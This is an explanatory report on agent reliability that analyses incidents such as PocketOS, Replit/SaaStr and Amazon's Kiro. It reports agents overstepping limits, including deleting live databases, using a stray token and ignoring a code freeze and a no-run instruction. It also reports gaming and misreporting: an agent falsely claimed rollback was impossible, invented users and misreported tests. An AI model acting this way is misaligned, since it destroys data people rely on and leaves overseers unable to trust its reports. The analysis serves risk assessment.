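# How reliable an autonomous AI agent must be in a given setting: the cost of its errors, acceptable error rates and recovery

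## What agents do and what makes their errors costly

An autonomous agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task without a person performing each step. People use agents to write and release software, answer customers, sort files, update records and move money. Agents make mistakes, and a mistake that takes one user an afternoon to fix can stop another user's business. How reliable an agent must be therefore depends on both the agent and the setting: what it can change, who relies on the result, and whether anyone can correct a mistake afterwards.

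The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, acknowledges that the term "agent" has no agreed definition. Still, most current agents are built on a large language model, a program that generates text. A chatbot built on the same kind of model can give bad advice, but the reader may notice and ignore it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when agents should hold back from acting, treats this as an informational failure. An agent's failure is operational, because its actions have effects that outlast the conversation.

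### How an agent acts

An agent works in a loop of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). The software that runs the loop, called the harness, sends the model the user's task and a list of tools. The model returns a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details, such as which file to delete or whom to email. The harness carries out the request and passes the result back to the model, which then produces the next request. Each such action is called a tool call.

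Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a duplicate booking. The agent might search the bookings, read two records, delete one and email the customer. Searching and reading change nothing, so if the agent picks the wrong customer during those steps, the mistake does no harm until the deletion. The email then makes it worse. An agent can therefore take many steps based on an early wrong assumption before it changes anything.

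AI agents increasingly have tools that let them act as well as read and analyse data. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 publicly available tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank account. Tools of the last kind rose from 27% of estimated use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein based the estimate on download data, which cover only part of the collection, and a download does not prove that an agent called the tool.

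To work on someone's email account or database, an agent also needs credentials: a password, secret key or token that the system checks before it accepts a command. The permissions attached to these credentials limit what an error can do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from four other countries, treats an agent's privileges as a direct measure of the risk it can introduce. One of its examples is a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

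A better language model may err less often, but an agent's tools and permissions determine whether an error can cause harm. On the scale of actions in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a fully autonomous agent that can only read data carries less risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. The comparison leaves out errors the person might catch before approving, but it shows why an agent's level of autonomy is a poor substitute for knowing what it can do.

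The damage an agent can do also depends on which systems its credential opens. A production system is the live system that users depend on. Developers usually keep a test or staging copy where they can try out changes without disturbing those users. A delete command can have the same wording on both, and the address in the command and the credential behind it determine which system loses its data. An agent working on a test copy can therefore damage the live system if its credential opens both.

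### Error rate, severity, blast radius and reversibility

A wrongful action is one the user did not want or had not authorised. An agent's error rate can be the share of its tool calls that are wrongful or the share of its tasks that contain a wrongful action, and the two can differ widely. If one call in 1,000 is wrongful and a task takes 50 calls, about one task in 20 will contain a wrongful action, assuming the errors are independent.

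Severity is how much harm one error does. Blast radius is how many people, records and systems one error can affect. Reversibility is whether someone can restore the state from before the error, and how quickly and at what cost.

Suppose an agent has a command that deletes a folder and everything in it, and runs it wrongly once in every 10,000 tasks. This error rate is the same in all four settings below.

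| Where the command runs | Severity | Blast radius | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scratch (throwaway) copy of a customer database | A few minutes' delay | One developer | Complete: the developer copies the data again |
| A student's only laptop, with a dissertation in the folder | Months of work gone | One person | Little or none, unless a copy exists elsewhere |
| A live database with a tested backup | An outage, and the loss of whatever customers entered since the last backup | Every customer | Nearly complete, perhaps within hours |
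| A live database without a backup | Loss of the records on which the business runs | Every customer | Slow and partial: staff rebuild what they can from emails and receipts |

The student's loss affects only one person, but it may be the worst thing that happens to that person all year. The two live databases have the same blast radius, but losing the one without a backup may end the company, while losing the one with a backup means a bad afternoon. The backup has to be tested, because one that nobody has ever restored may turn out to be damaged, out of date or within reach of the same command. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reported that PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software, had its backups on the same volume that its agent deleted.

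Some real losses do not fit a single row. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server deleted the finished season of the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, an athletic competition show. The backup system had failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again, but this meant repeating months of work. The claim that an agent was responsible comes from sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet, while the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI.

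A yes-or-no label for reversibility would miss such cases. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes:

- No effect: the action changes nothing outside the agent.
- Restorable: the agent or its user can put back exactly what was there.
- Compensable: a further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known cost, as a refund may do for a wrong charge.
- Hard to recover: repair needs another person, an outside process or an open-ended effort.
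- Irreversible: nobody can recall the consequence or make up for it.

Waghmare and Sufi set three strict conditions for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever wants to restore it has the authority to do so without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. An email to a customer fails the last condition even if the sender later deletes the message. Restoring an old version can also do damage. In their small file tests, putting back the whole earlier file erased later work in all eight cases where somebody had since edited it.

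An error can be irreversible but minor, or reversible but serious. Nobody can unsend a newsletter that went out twice, but each reader loses only a few seconds. If a company wrongly charges ten thousand accounts, it can refund the money, but some customers may miss a rent payment before the refund arrives.

### Failing a task and doing damage

Developers commonly judge agents by their success rate, the share of tasks completed correctly, but this is a poor measure of the damage agents cause. An agent that cannot log in to a booking system, reports the problem and stops has failed at its task but harmed nobody. Another agent may complete its task and cause harm in the process. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to keep a system running without interruption, which disables security updates because they require a reboot. The agent achieves its goal but leaves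 the system easier to break into. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* mentions a user whose dissertation and personal files disappeared after an agent was told only to find duplicate articles. The story is second-hand and has almost no detail, but it matches the case of the student's laptop in the table.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, built this distinction into their measurements. They set rules for each test, such as a ban on unauthorised changes, and scored two things apart from task success: how often an agent broke a rule, and how bad the breaches were when they occurred. A low-severity breach counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. The two figures combine into a safety score:

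safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a breach × average severity of those breaches)

The formula can give the same score to agents that pose different risks. An agent that commits low-severity breaches in 10% of its tasks scores 1 − (0.10 × 0.25) = 0.975. An agent that commits high-severity breaches in 2.5% of its tasks also scores 1 − (0.025 × 1) = 0.975. A shopkeeper might tolerate the first agent but refuse the second. Rabanser and colleagues publish the two components separately, and they keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

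One study tested 15 models, partly on a simulated customer-service desk where agents issued refunds and changed bookings. The most common rule violations were wrong charges and refunds. The newest models broke fewer rules, and high-severity violations were rare. These results come from only 26 tasks, and a language model did the judging, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would do damage in a real business.

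### How often agents take actions that nobody can undo

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the service through which outside developers use Claude. Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls. Of these, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73%. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

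Even at 0.8%, agents would take 8,000 irreversible actions in every million calls. A company whose agents handle 200 tasks a day, at 50 calls each, makes 10,000 calls and would see about 80 such actions daily. Most of them are presumably what the user wanted, so the 0.8% is not an error rate. If one in a hundred were wrong, there would be 80 irreversible mistakes per million calls, and if one in a thousand were wrong, there would be eight. Anthropic did not measure the fraction that were wrong, which is more important for a deployer to know than the 0.8%.

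Some uses also differ greatly from the average. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls, and sampling by call gives extra weight to work with many small steps, such as repeated edits to a file. Most such edits are easy to reverse. An agent that answers customers' emails could plausibly send one message for every ten calls, which would make 10% of its actions irreversible. Anthropic also found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones.

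Claude's classifications are uncertain. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data, and where they could check by hand, they found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as an upper bound, though it notes that a customer may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Claude saw each call in its immediate context but not the whole chain of actions, so it would miss a series of calls that each looked harmless but together did damage. It also could not reliably tell live work from tests, and some of the riskiest actions in the sample were probably simulated. The data come from one provider and cover late 2025 to early 2026, when, according to Stein's figures, the tools in use were changing fast.

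The label "irreversible" is also hard to apply consistently. Waghmare and Sufi keep a register of 536 agent tools, and their draft labels class 115 of them (21%) as irreversible. This is consistent with Anthropic's 0.8%, because an agent may call a harmless search tool hundreds of times for each call to a dangerous one. But when Sufi reviewed a sample of the register with AI suggestions available, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were higher. Since labels varied this much within one project, Anthropic might well have got a noticeably different percentage with another classifier.

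From published averages, a deployer can thus learn roughly what agents do, but very little about what one agent may safely do in one place. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but each organisation has to work out which of its tasks qualify. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, yet unacceptable on its own. The deployer therefore has to start from the setting and estimate how much harm one wrongful action would do there, including to people who never chose to use the agent, and how often that could happen before the agent was no longer worth having. The deployer also has to establish who would repair the damage, from what backup copy, and how long the repair would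 take.

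## How to analyse a data-deletion incident

Before estimating what a wrongful action would cost, a deployer can study cases in which one has already happened. News reports are a poor guide on their own, because they tend to lead with the agent's behaviour. In the cases below, the size of the loss depended just as much on permissions, backups and how soon somebody got help. Seven questions bring these out:

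1. What did the user ask for? This includes the task, the rules the agent had, and the system it was supposed to work on.
2. What set off the deviation? Look for the last ordinary step before the wrongful action, such as an error message or an empty search result.
3. Which credential let the action through? Find out who created it, for what purpose, and what else it opened.
4. Which check was missing? The harness, the credential and the service that received the command could each have stopped the action.
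5. How did anyone notice, and how soon?
6. What came back? Note which copy it came from, how long the restoration took and how much was still missing afterwards.
7. Who bore the loss? Include people who had never heard of the agent.

The task and the trigger help show how such an error could recur. The credential and the missing check explain how severe the damage was and how far it spread, and the recovery shows how much of it anyone could reverse. Recording the source of each answer helps, because a log entry deserves more trust than a company's statement or the agent's own explanation. The last step is to go back along the chain and ask at each point whether a change there alone would have prevented or reduced the loss.

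### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. The main account of its incident is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the day after. He was using Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent, set to run Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS rented its servers and storage from Railway, a cloud hosting company.

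The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of storage on which Railway keeps a customer's data. To do this, it used a token it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to the rest of the account. The agent sent a single command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. Nine seconds later, the live database had been deleted, apparently along with its backups.

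Cursor did not stop the command, and Railway carried it out at once. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, as Abdelwahab explained for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway had already built this safeguard, but only for the dashboard, the route people normally used.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token, so every token was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab wrote that this token had the widest scope available, and listed narrower kinds that cover a single workspace, project or environment. Both may be partly right. The narrower kinds restrict where a token works, but Crane also wanted to restrict what it could do, so that a token for web domains could not delete storage. A token for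 one project could presumably still have deleted that project's volumes. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which kind to pick.

It is also unclear which mode Cursor was in. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, quotes a later post in which Crane wrote that the agent was in Plan Mode. Cursor says that in this mode an agent can only read until the user approves its plan. Either Cursor failed to enforce that restriction, or Crane is wrong and somebody had let the agent run commands without approval. An investigator would first ask for the session's logs, which would show which of these happened.

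Crane does not explain how he discovered the deletion, but he had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. The loss of a whole live database is easy to notice. If an agent instead wrongly changed one booking in fifty, the errors might go unnoticed for weeks, and by then the backups would contain them too.

Reports differ on the date of the deletion. Crane says it happened on a Friday, one day after 23 April, which makes it Friday 24 April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, give the same date. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, for ABC News, Leib (2026) calls the following Sunday the day after the incident, which would move the deletion to Saturday, the day Crane published his post.

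The commonly reported "30-hour outage" also needs correcting. In Crane's post, 30 hours is the time between the deletion and his writing. By then his customers were working again from a three-month-old backup, and Railway had not told him whether it could recover anything newer. The service was therefore back within about 30 hours, with large gaps in its data. Recovering the missing three months of data took about two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

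The reports also conflict on how much data survived, mostly because some of them predate the recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) described the destruction as irretrievable. Its follow-up, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), reported that Railway had restored the data "apparently in full". Crane announced the recovery himself, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data back. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, still lists "significant data loss", which matches the early reports but not the outcome. PocketOS probably lost little or none of its stored data permanently, but the evidence for this is the two companies' own statements, and neither has published a count of records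 before and after.

The data came from a copy that Crane did not know about. Techzine reported that the backups were on the deleted volume, but this applied only to the backups that customers could see. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes those backups. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, in case of hardware failure or a natural disaster. He added that the agent's command had made the customer's backups look unavailable on the dashboard.

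Cooper told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after he and Crane made contact. Nearly all of the two days therefore seems to have gone into reaching someone who knew another copy existed and could restore it. A deployer who planned only for the technical restoration would have estimated a recovery time of half an hour.

On 13 April, eleven days earlier, the same API command had deleted another customer's database volume. A Railway employee told that customer on the company's support forum that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's statement that Railway keeps disaster backups whether or not a customer has set up any. Perhaps the employee did not know about them, or perhaps Railway did not normally use them to repair customers' mistakes.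 In either case, PocketOS could not have counted on the recovery it eventually got.

The rental companies and their customers bore much of the loss. On Saturday morning people came to collect cars, and the companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment service Stripe was still charging them. He expected the clean-up to take weeks. The recovery on Sunday presumably shortened that work, but staff would still have had to merge the recovered data with what they had entered over the weekend.

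A change at any of several points would have altered the outcome. Without the token in that file, the agent could not have sent this command, though it might have found another credential. If the API had delayed deletions as the dashboard did, PocketOS could have undone the deletion itself. Railway has since added this delay. A nightly copy with another provider would have limited the certain loss to about a day of bookings. A more careful model might have avoided this deletion, but another agent or an employee could still have used the token by mistake.

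### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, tested Replit in July 2025. On this platform, users describe an app in ordinary language and an agent builds and runs it. Lemkin was building a front end for a database of business contacts and had been working with the agent for nine days, according to a news article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The Stack (2025) reported that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

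Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody may change anything until further notice. The agent also had an explicit instruction to make no more changes without permission. It still ran a database command, `npm run db:push`, and Lemkin returned to find the live data gone. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), which reproduces several of his posts, identifies the command from the agent's own answers. Developers normally use this kind of command to make a database's structure match their code, and it can delete data in the process.

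The trigger is much less certain. Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked after some queries returned nothing. No other evidence for this explanation has come out.

The agent could already change the live database from the development version of the app, without needing a stray token. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this "should never be possible", and the company began to separate the two databases within days. The freeze seems to have existed only as text in the conversation. Lemkin had told the agent to stop, but no software would block its commands if it carried on.

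The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore a database and that the agent had destroyed every earlier version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune describes this as a manual recovery, while the article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Both accounts can be true if Lemkin started Replit's rollback himself. He posted about both the deletion and the recovery on 18 July, so the data was probably missing for a day or less.

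The correct answer, that a rollback also reverses changes to the database, was in Replit's own introductory documentation, which The Stack quotes. Masad explained that the agent had no access to the proper internal documentation. Lemkin later told Fortune that such a deletion might well happen to him again, but that next time he would challenge the agent's account of it.

The agent's wrong answer about recovery may be the most useful detail of the incident for other users. Had Lemkin accepted it and started again, he would have abandoned data that he could still restore. PocketOS had a similar problem when its backups looked unavailable on Railway's dashboard. In both cases the first information about recovery was too pessimistic and came from the system that had just failed. After a deletion, the user should therefore stop the agent and ask the hosting company directly what copies exist,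 before anyone writes new data over the old.

The reported size of the loss also comes from the agent. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent told Lemkin that it had deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. These numbers may be right, but LatestLY reports that the same agent had made up 4,000 users and misreported test results. It also claimed to have destroyed "months of work" in an app that was nine days old, although some of the contacts may well have been older than the app. A count from the restored database would show how many records were lost.

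Lemkin suffered most of the harm. NDTV (2025) reported that Masad promised him a refund and an investigation. The AI Incident Database also lists the end users of the SaaStr database among those harmed, but the accounts of the incident describe no specific harm to them. The Stack doubts that "production" was the right word for a quickly built test project. If that doubt is justified, the case is better evidence of how an agent can bypass an instruction than of how much such a deletion harms a working business.

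### Three less certain cases

Some incidents leave most of the seven questions unanswered. For the deleted Swedish season of *The Challenge* (October 2026), accounts differ even on whether an agent was involved. TV4 attributed the deletion to human error, which could include giving an agent too much access, but the broadcaster also ruled out AI. The case is good evidence of the damage a failed backup can cause, but little can be learned from it about agents until somebody publishes the server's logs.

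The evidence for the deleted dissertation is even weaker. Crane mentions it in his post and says the user was working with Cursor and also lost the operating system and applications. HotHardware also mentions it, in an article about PocketOS, but may be repeating Crane's account. If so, the two mentions count as one source.

Crane also describes a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user told the agent not to run anything. The agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands, deleting files and stopping programs. According to Crane, a member of Cursor's team publicly blamed a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits. The deleted files were tracked by a version-control program, so the user could normally have restored any version saved there, but not edits made since the last one.

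| Incident | Setting | Data lost at first | Backup | Time to recover | Who suffered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Live database of a small software company | Whole database, with three months of bookings missing from the newest usable backup | Old copy at once, newer data from the hosting company | About 30 hours or less for a partial service, about two days for the data | Rental companies, their customers and PocketOS |
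| SaaStr on Replit, July 2025 | Live database of a nine-day-old app | About 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, by the agent's count | Replit's rollback, which the agent called impossible | Probably a day or less | Mainly Lemkin |
| *The Challenge*, October 2026 (agent's role disputed) | Television production server | Finished edit of a season | Failed, but the raw footage survived | Months of repeated editing | Editors and the broadcaster |
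| Dissertation (second-hand) | Personal computer | Dissertation, personal files, applications and operating system | Unknown | Unknown | One user |
| Cursor user, December 2025 (second-hand) | Software project | Tracked files | Version history, for saved versions | Unknown | One developer |

In the two best-documented cases, an agent wiped a live database, but nearly all the data was recovered because the hosting company held a copy that the agent's command had not destroyed. The television editors still had their footage but were worse off because they had lost the work done on it. When assessing the loss, it is therefore more useful to ask what work people would have to redo, and whether anyone would be waiting for them, than how much data was deleted.

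### How far to trust the accounts

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the people who suffered them. They know what they lost but may not know why, and they have reasons to present themselves well. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he published his post, and Railway had other customers to reassure. Admissions that don't help the party making them are therefore more convincing than its complaints. Crane admits that his newest usable backup was three months old, and Abdelwahab that Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, with no way to undo it.

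News reports add errors of their own. Leib describes Cursor as Railway's code editor, but Cursor belongs to a different company and Railway hosted the data. Many of the other reports on PocketOS retell Crane's post, so their agreement adds little support for what he wrote.

The agents' "confessions" need the most caution. Crane presents his agent's written explanation as proof that it knew the rules and broke them. But a language model produces such an explanation as it does any other text, by plausibly continuing the conversation. Several commenters on Hacker News made this objection, and one argued that the model has no "why" to report.

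An investigator can check some parts of an agent's account of what it did wrong. If the earlier commands are still in the conversation, the model can describe them accurately, and the investigator can compare its description with the logs. The investigator can also look up the rules in the agent's settings. But the model has no record of what caused it to choose a command, so words such as "panicked" and "guessed" are at best a hypothesis.

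A reader who took the PocketOS agent's confession at face value would miss a possible flaw in its rules. The agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, but the one system rule it quotes forbids destructive commands in Git, a version-control program, and deleting a Railway volume is not a Git command. The rule may have been too narrow to cover the deletion, which would matter a good deal to anyone writing such rules.

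The wording of a question also influences the agent's answer. Lemkin asked the Replit agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, and it agreed. When he asked it to rate the severity of the catastrophe, it answered 95 out of 100, though he was able to reverse the loss. An investigator would do better to ask for the exact commands the agent ran, in order, and then check them.

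Even a perfect account of an incident cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many similar tasks went well. If the press reported ten serious deletions in a year, the rate would be one in 100,000 if agents had carried out a million tasks in which such a deletion was possible, but one in ten million if they had carried out a hundred million. The number of deletions is also uncertain, since many victims tell only their hosting company. The support thread from 13 April had a single reply, while Crane's post about the same command had more than 6.8 million views within days.

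An incident is good evidence that a failure can happen, how it can happen and what damage it can do. One well-documented case is enough to show that an agent may search unrelated files for a token. A deployer can use such a case to estimate severity and recovery time, but needs tests or records of ordinary use to estimate frequency.

### The dispute over blame

Four parties had a part in the PocketOS deletion: the customer, the hosting company (Railway), the maker of the tool (Cursor) and the maker of the model (Anthropic). Crane mainly blamed Railway. He argued that rules written into an agent's instructions are only advice, so the services that carry out its commands have to enforce the limits. He also held Cursor responsible for advertising guardrails that had not worked, and left Anthropic's responsibility for later discussion.

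Cooper was more critical of PocketOS. He called the agent a "rogue customer AI" to which the customer had given a token with full permissions, though he acknowledged that the API lacked the delayed deletion Railway used elsewhere. Many people online criticised PocketOS more harshly for leaving a powerful token where an agent could read it, not checking what the token could do and keeping no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, a sentence Crane himself quotes. One commenter on Hacker News thought a company with a three-month-old backup was heading for trouble with or without an agent.

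Others defended Crane, arguing that customers have to rely on what suppliers tell them. Hardly anyone who stores files with Amazon checks how the company protects them. Cursor had advertised protection against destructive commands, and Railway had offered backups as a safety feature. A customer who believed both claims was careless about the details, but such trust is not unusual.

Commenters also disagreed about whether a person could have made the same mistake. Abdelwahab argued that people know the difference between staging and production even where an API treats them alike, and that they stop and ask for help after an error. One commenter replied that a person could easily have deleted the volume, believing it belonged only to staging. If the commenter is right, Railway's API was unsafe for everybody, and the agent only exposed the fault. But a person would have been less likely to search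 an unrelated file for a token to get past an obstacle in a routine task.

The argument about the model concerns how likely it was to issue a disastrous command. Some commenters held that a language model can in principle produce any command, so the user must assume that it will eventually produce a disastrous one. Others objected that ceilings can collapse too, but people walk under them because the risk is small enough. A third group asked how anyone could know how small the risk was for an agent. This third point is the strongest, because neither Crane nor his critics had a measured error rate for this agent in this setting. The model should not have deleted the data, but without an error rate a deployer cannot judge whether using it was reasonable.

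On the evidence so far, Railway and PocketOS share most of the responsibility for the size of the loss. Railway already offered an undo period on its dashboard, and its staff had seen the same command delete another customer's data eleven days earlier. Railway extended the undo period to the API within days of Crane's post, so the change cannot have been very hard. PocketOS could have kept a separate copy of its data without anyone's help. Cursor and Anthropic are responsible for the part of the chain where the wrongful action began, but their share is harder to judge without the session's logs. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company by the time Railway restored the data.

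The Replit case caused less argument about which supplier was responsible, since one company ran the agent, the platform and the database, and Masad quickly accepted that the deletion was unacceptable. The Stack still criticised Lemkin for believing the agent without reading the documentation. But he tried the rollback that the agent had called impossible, and it saved his data.

None of this helped the rental companies on the Saturday morning. They had not chosen the agent, the token or the hosting company, and their supplier, a small business, was itself waiting for an answer from Railway.

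## How the size of an organisation changes the loss

PocketOS was a small company, but its agent's mistake left other businesses without their bookings. A larger supplier would have exposed more people to the same error, though it might also have had staff who could restore the data that morning. To compare such cases, a deployer can estimate the loss from one error:

loss = (people affected × loss per person per hour × hours until repair) + permanent losses

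The "people" can be businesses, as long as the hourly figure is also per business. Permanent losses are those that remain after the repair, such as records nobody can rebuild or customers who leave.

As an example with invented figures, suppose two companies sell appointment software to dental practices, and a practice loses £100 for each hour it cannot see its appointments. The small company has 60 practices on one database. The large company has 50,000 practices but tries each change on 1% of them first (a staged release). An agent at each company makes a change that deletes the appointments of every practice the change reaches.

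| | Small company | Large company with staged release | Large company without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practices affected | 60 | 500 | 50,000 |
| Hours until repair | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss during the wait | £96,000 | £100,000 | £10 million |
| Permanent losses | £24,000 | £20,000 | £2 million |
| Total | £120,000 | £120,000 | £12 million |

The small company and the large company with staged release cause the same total loss, £120,000. But if each practice pays £100 a month, that is 20 months' revenue for the small company and less than a day's for the large one.

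The practices bear most of this loss at first. Some of it then reaches the supplier as refunds, legal claims and cancelled contracts. A deployer should therefore estimate both the total loss to everyone and the part its own organisation would have to pay, which it can compare with its reserves. A contract that caps the supplier's liability lowers only the supplier's part, not the total.

The hourly loss is the hardest part to estimate because it changes over time. A receptionist can manage the first hour from memory, but after a week patients start going elsewhere. Low, middle and high estimates show the uncertainty better than a single number. If even a loss as small as the low estimate would close the business, the deployer doesn't need a more precise figure.

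### How the number of runs changes the risk

Large organisations also usually run their agents more often. Suppose an agent takes one wrongful action per 100,000 runs, where a run is one complete task. At 10 runs a day, 100,000 runs take 10,000 days, so wrongful actions are on average about 27 years apart. At 100,000 runs a day, there is an average of one every day. The table assumes that errors are independent.

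| Runs a day | Average time between wrongful actions | Average number a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 years | 0.04 | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 100 days | 3.7 | 97% |
| 100,000 | 1 day | 365 | Practically certain |

The small organisation could have a wrongful action long before the 27-year average. The chance is about one in 28 in the first year and in each year after that, which is a serious risk if the action would end the business. The large organisation is certain to have wrongful actions, so it needs a routine for dealing with them and must make sure that none of them is catastrophic.

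At the same error rate, the maker of the agent faces wrongful actions far more often than any one small company does. If 10,000 small companies each run the agent 10 times a day, an average of one company a day suffers a wrongful action, while nearly all the others have never had one.

A small organisation also learns less from its own experience. At 10 runs a day, it has about an 83% chance of seeing no wrongful action in five years. If the agent took wrongful actions five times as often, that chance would still be about 40%. An organisation large enough to see one wrongful action a day could notice such a difference within weeks.

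Real errors are often not independent, because one wrong assumption can affect many runs. A large organisation must therefore prepare for software to repeat one mistake hundreds of times before anybody notices. Staged releases, separate credentials for each system and on-call staff who can restore data all help to contain the damage, but only if the organisation applies these safeguards to its agents. A small company may have one hosting account and one person who knows how to use the backups.

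### Amazon's Kiro agent in December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers used. According to the Financial Times, which cited four people familiar with the matter, this happened after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS normally required a second person to approve such changes, but employees told the newspaper that the engineers had not required this approval and that the agent had the same permissions as its operator.

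In a rebuttal published in February 2026, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can use). It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 geographic regions. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

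AWS told Capacity that the event affected one of its two regions in mainland China. But Quinn (2026) wrote in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Cost Explorer went down for AWS's whole mainland China operation, and criticised Amazon for presenting this as one region in 39. Both accounts could be right if the tool ran in one region but served customers in the two.

The two explanations of the cause conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. The newspaper's sources described what the agent did, while Amazon explained why it was able to do it, telling the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In its rebuttal, Amazon called the interruption "brief" without giving a duration, and did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* records both versions and treats Kiro's part as reported rather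 than confirmed. The public evidence supports little more than that, because the sources are anonymous and Amazon's review is internal.

Amazon is probably right that the permissions made the damage possible. But a person or an agent still had to use them to delete anything. To know whether Kiro made the deletion more likely, we would have to compare how often agents and engineers choose to delete a live environment when they have the same permissions. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no rates.

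Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about a second incident. Several employees told the newspaper that an earlier outage had involved Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Yet the newspaper had quoted Amazon as saying that "both instances" were user error, and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Most likely, a second incident did occur inside Amazon, and the two sides disagree about whether it counts as an AWS outage.

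The loss in December was probably small. Customers could not look up their spending for up to 13 hours, but their websites and databases kept running. In October 2025, by contrast, a 15-hour AWS outage took many customers' apps offline, including ChatGPT. The two events lasted about the same time, so the difference in loss came almost entirely from how many people were affected and how much each of them lost per hour. AWS runs its services and regions separately, which presumably helped keep the December event small. At a company with everything in one environment, an agent that made the same choice could have taken down the whole business.

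Amazon says it then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, and the Financial Times reports that it also trained staff. Quinn objects that peer review needs engineers, and that Amazon had been laying off thousands of employees while pushing the rest to use AI tools. The Financial Times reports that the company had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. If the number of AI-assisted changes rises while the number of reviewers falls, each reviewer has less time per change and may approve changes without checking them properly.

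### Amazon's shops and the disputed sign-off rule

The March 2026 outages at Amazon's online shop lasted fewer hours but affected many more people. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported four high-severity incidents in one week. During one, customers could not check out, see prices or open their account information for six hours. That outage affected millions of customers, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. The sales Amazon missed in those six hours would overstate its loss, because some shoppers will have come back later and bought the same things.

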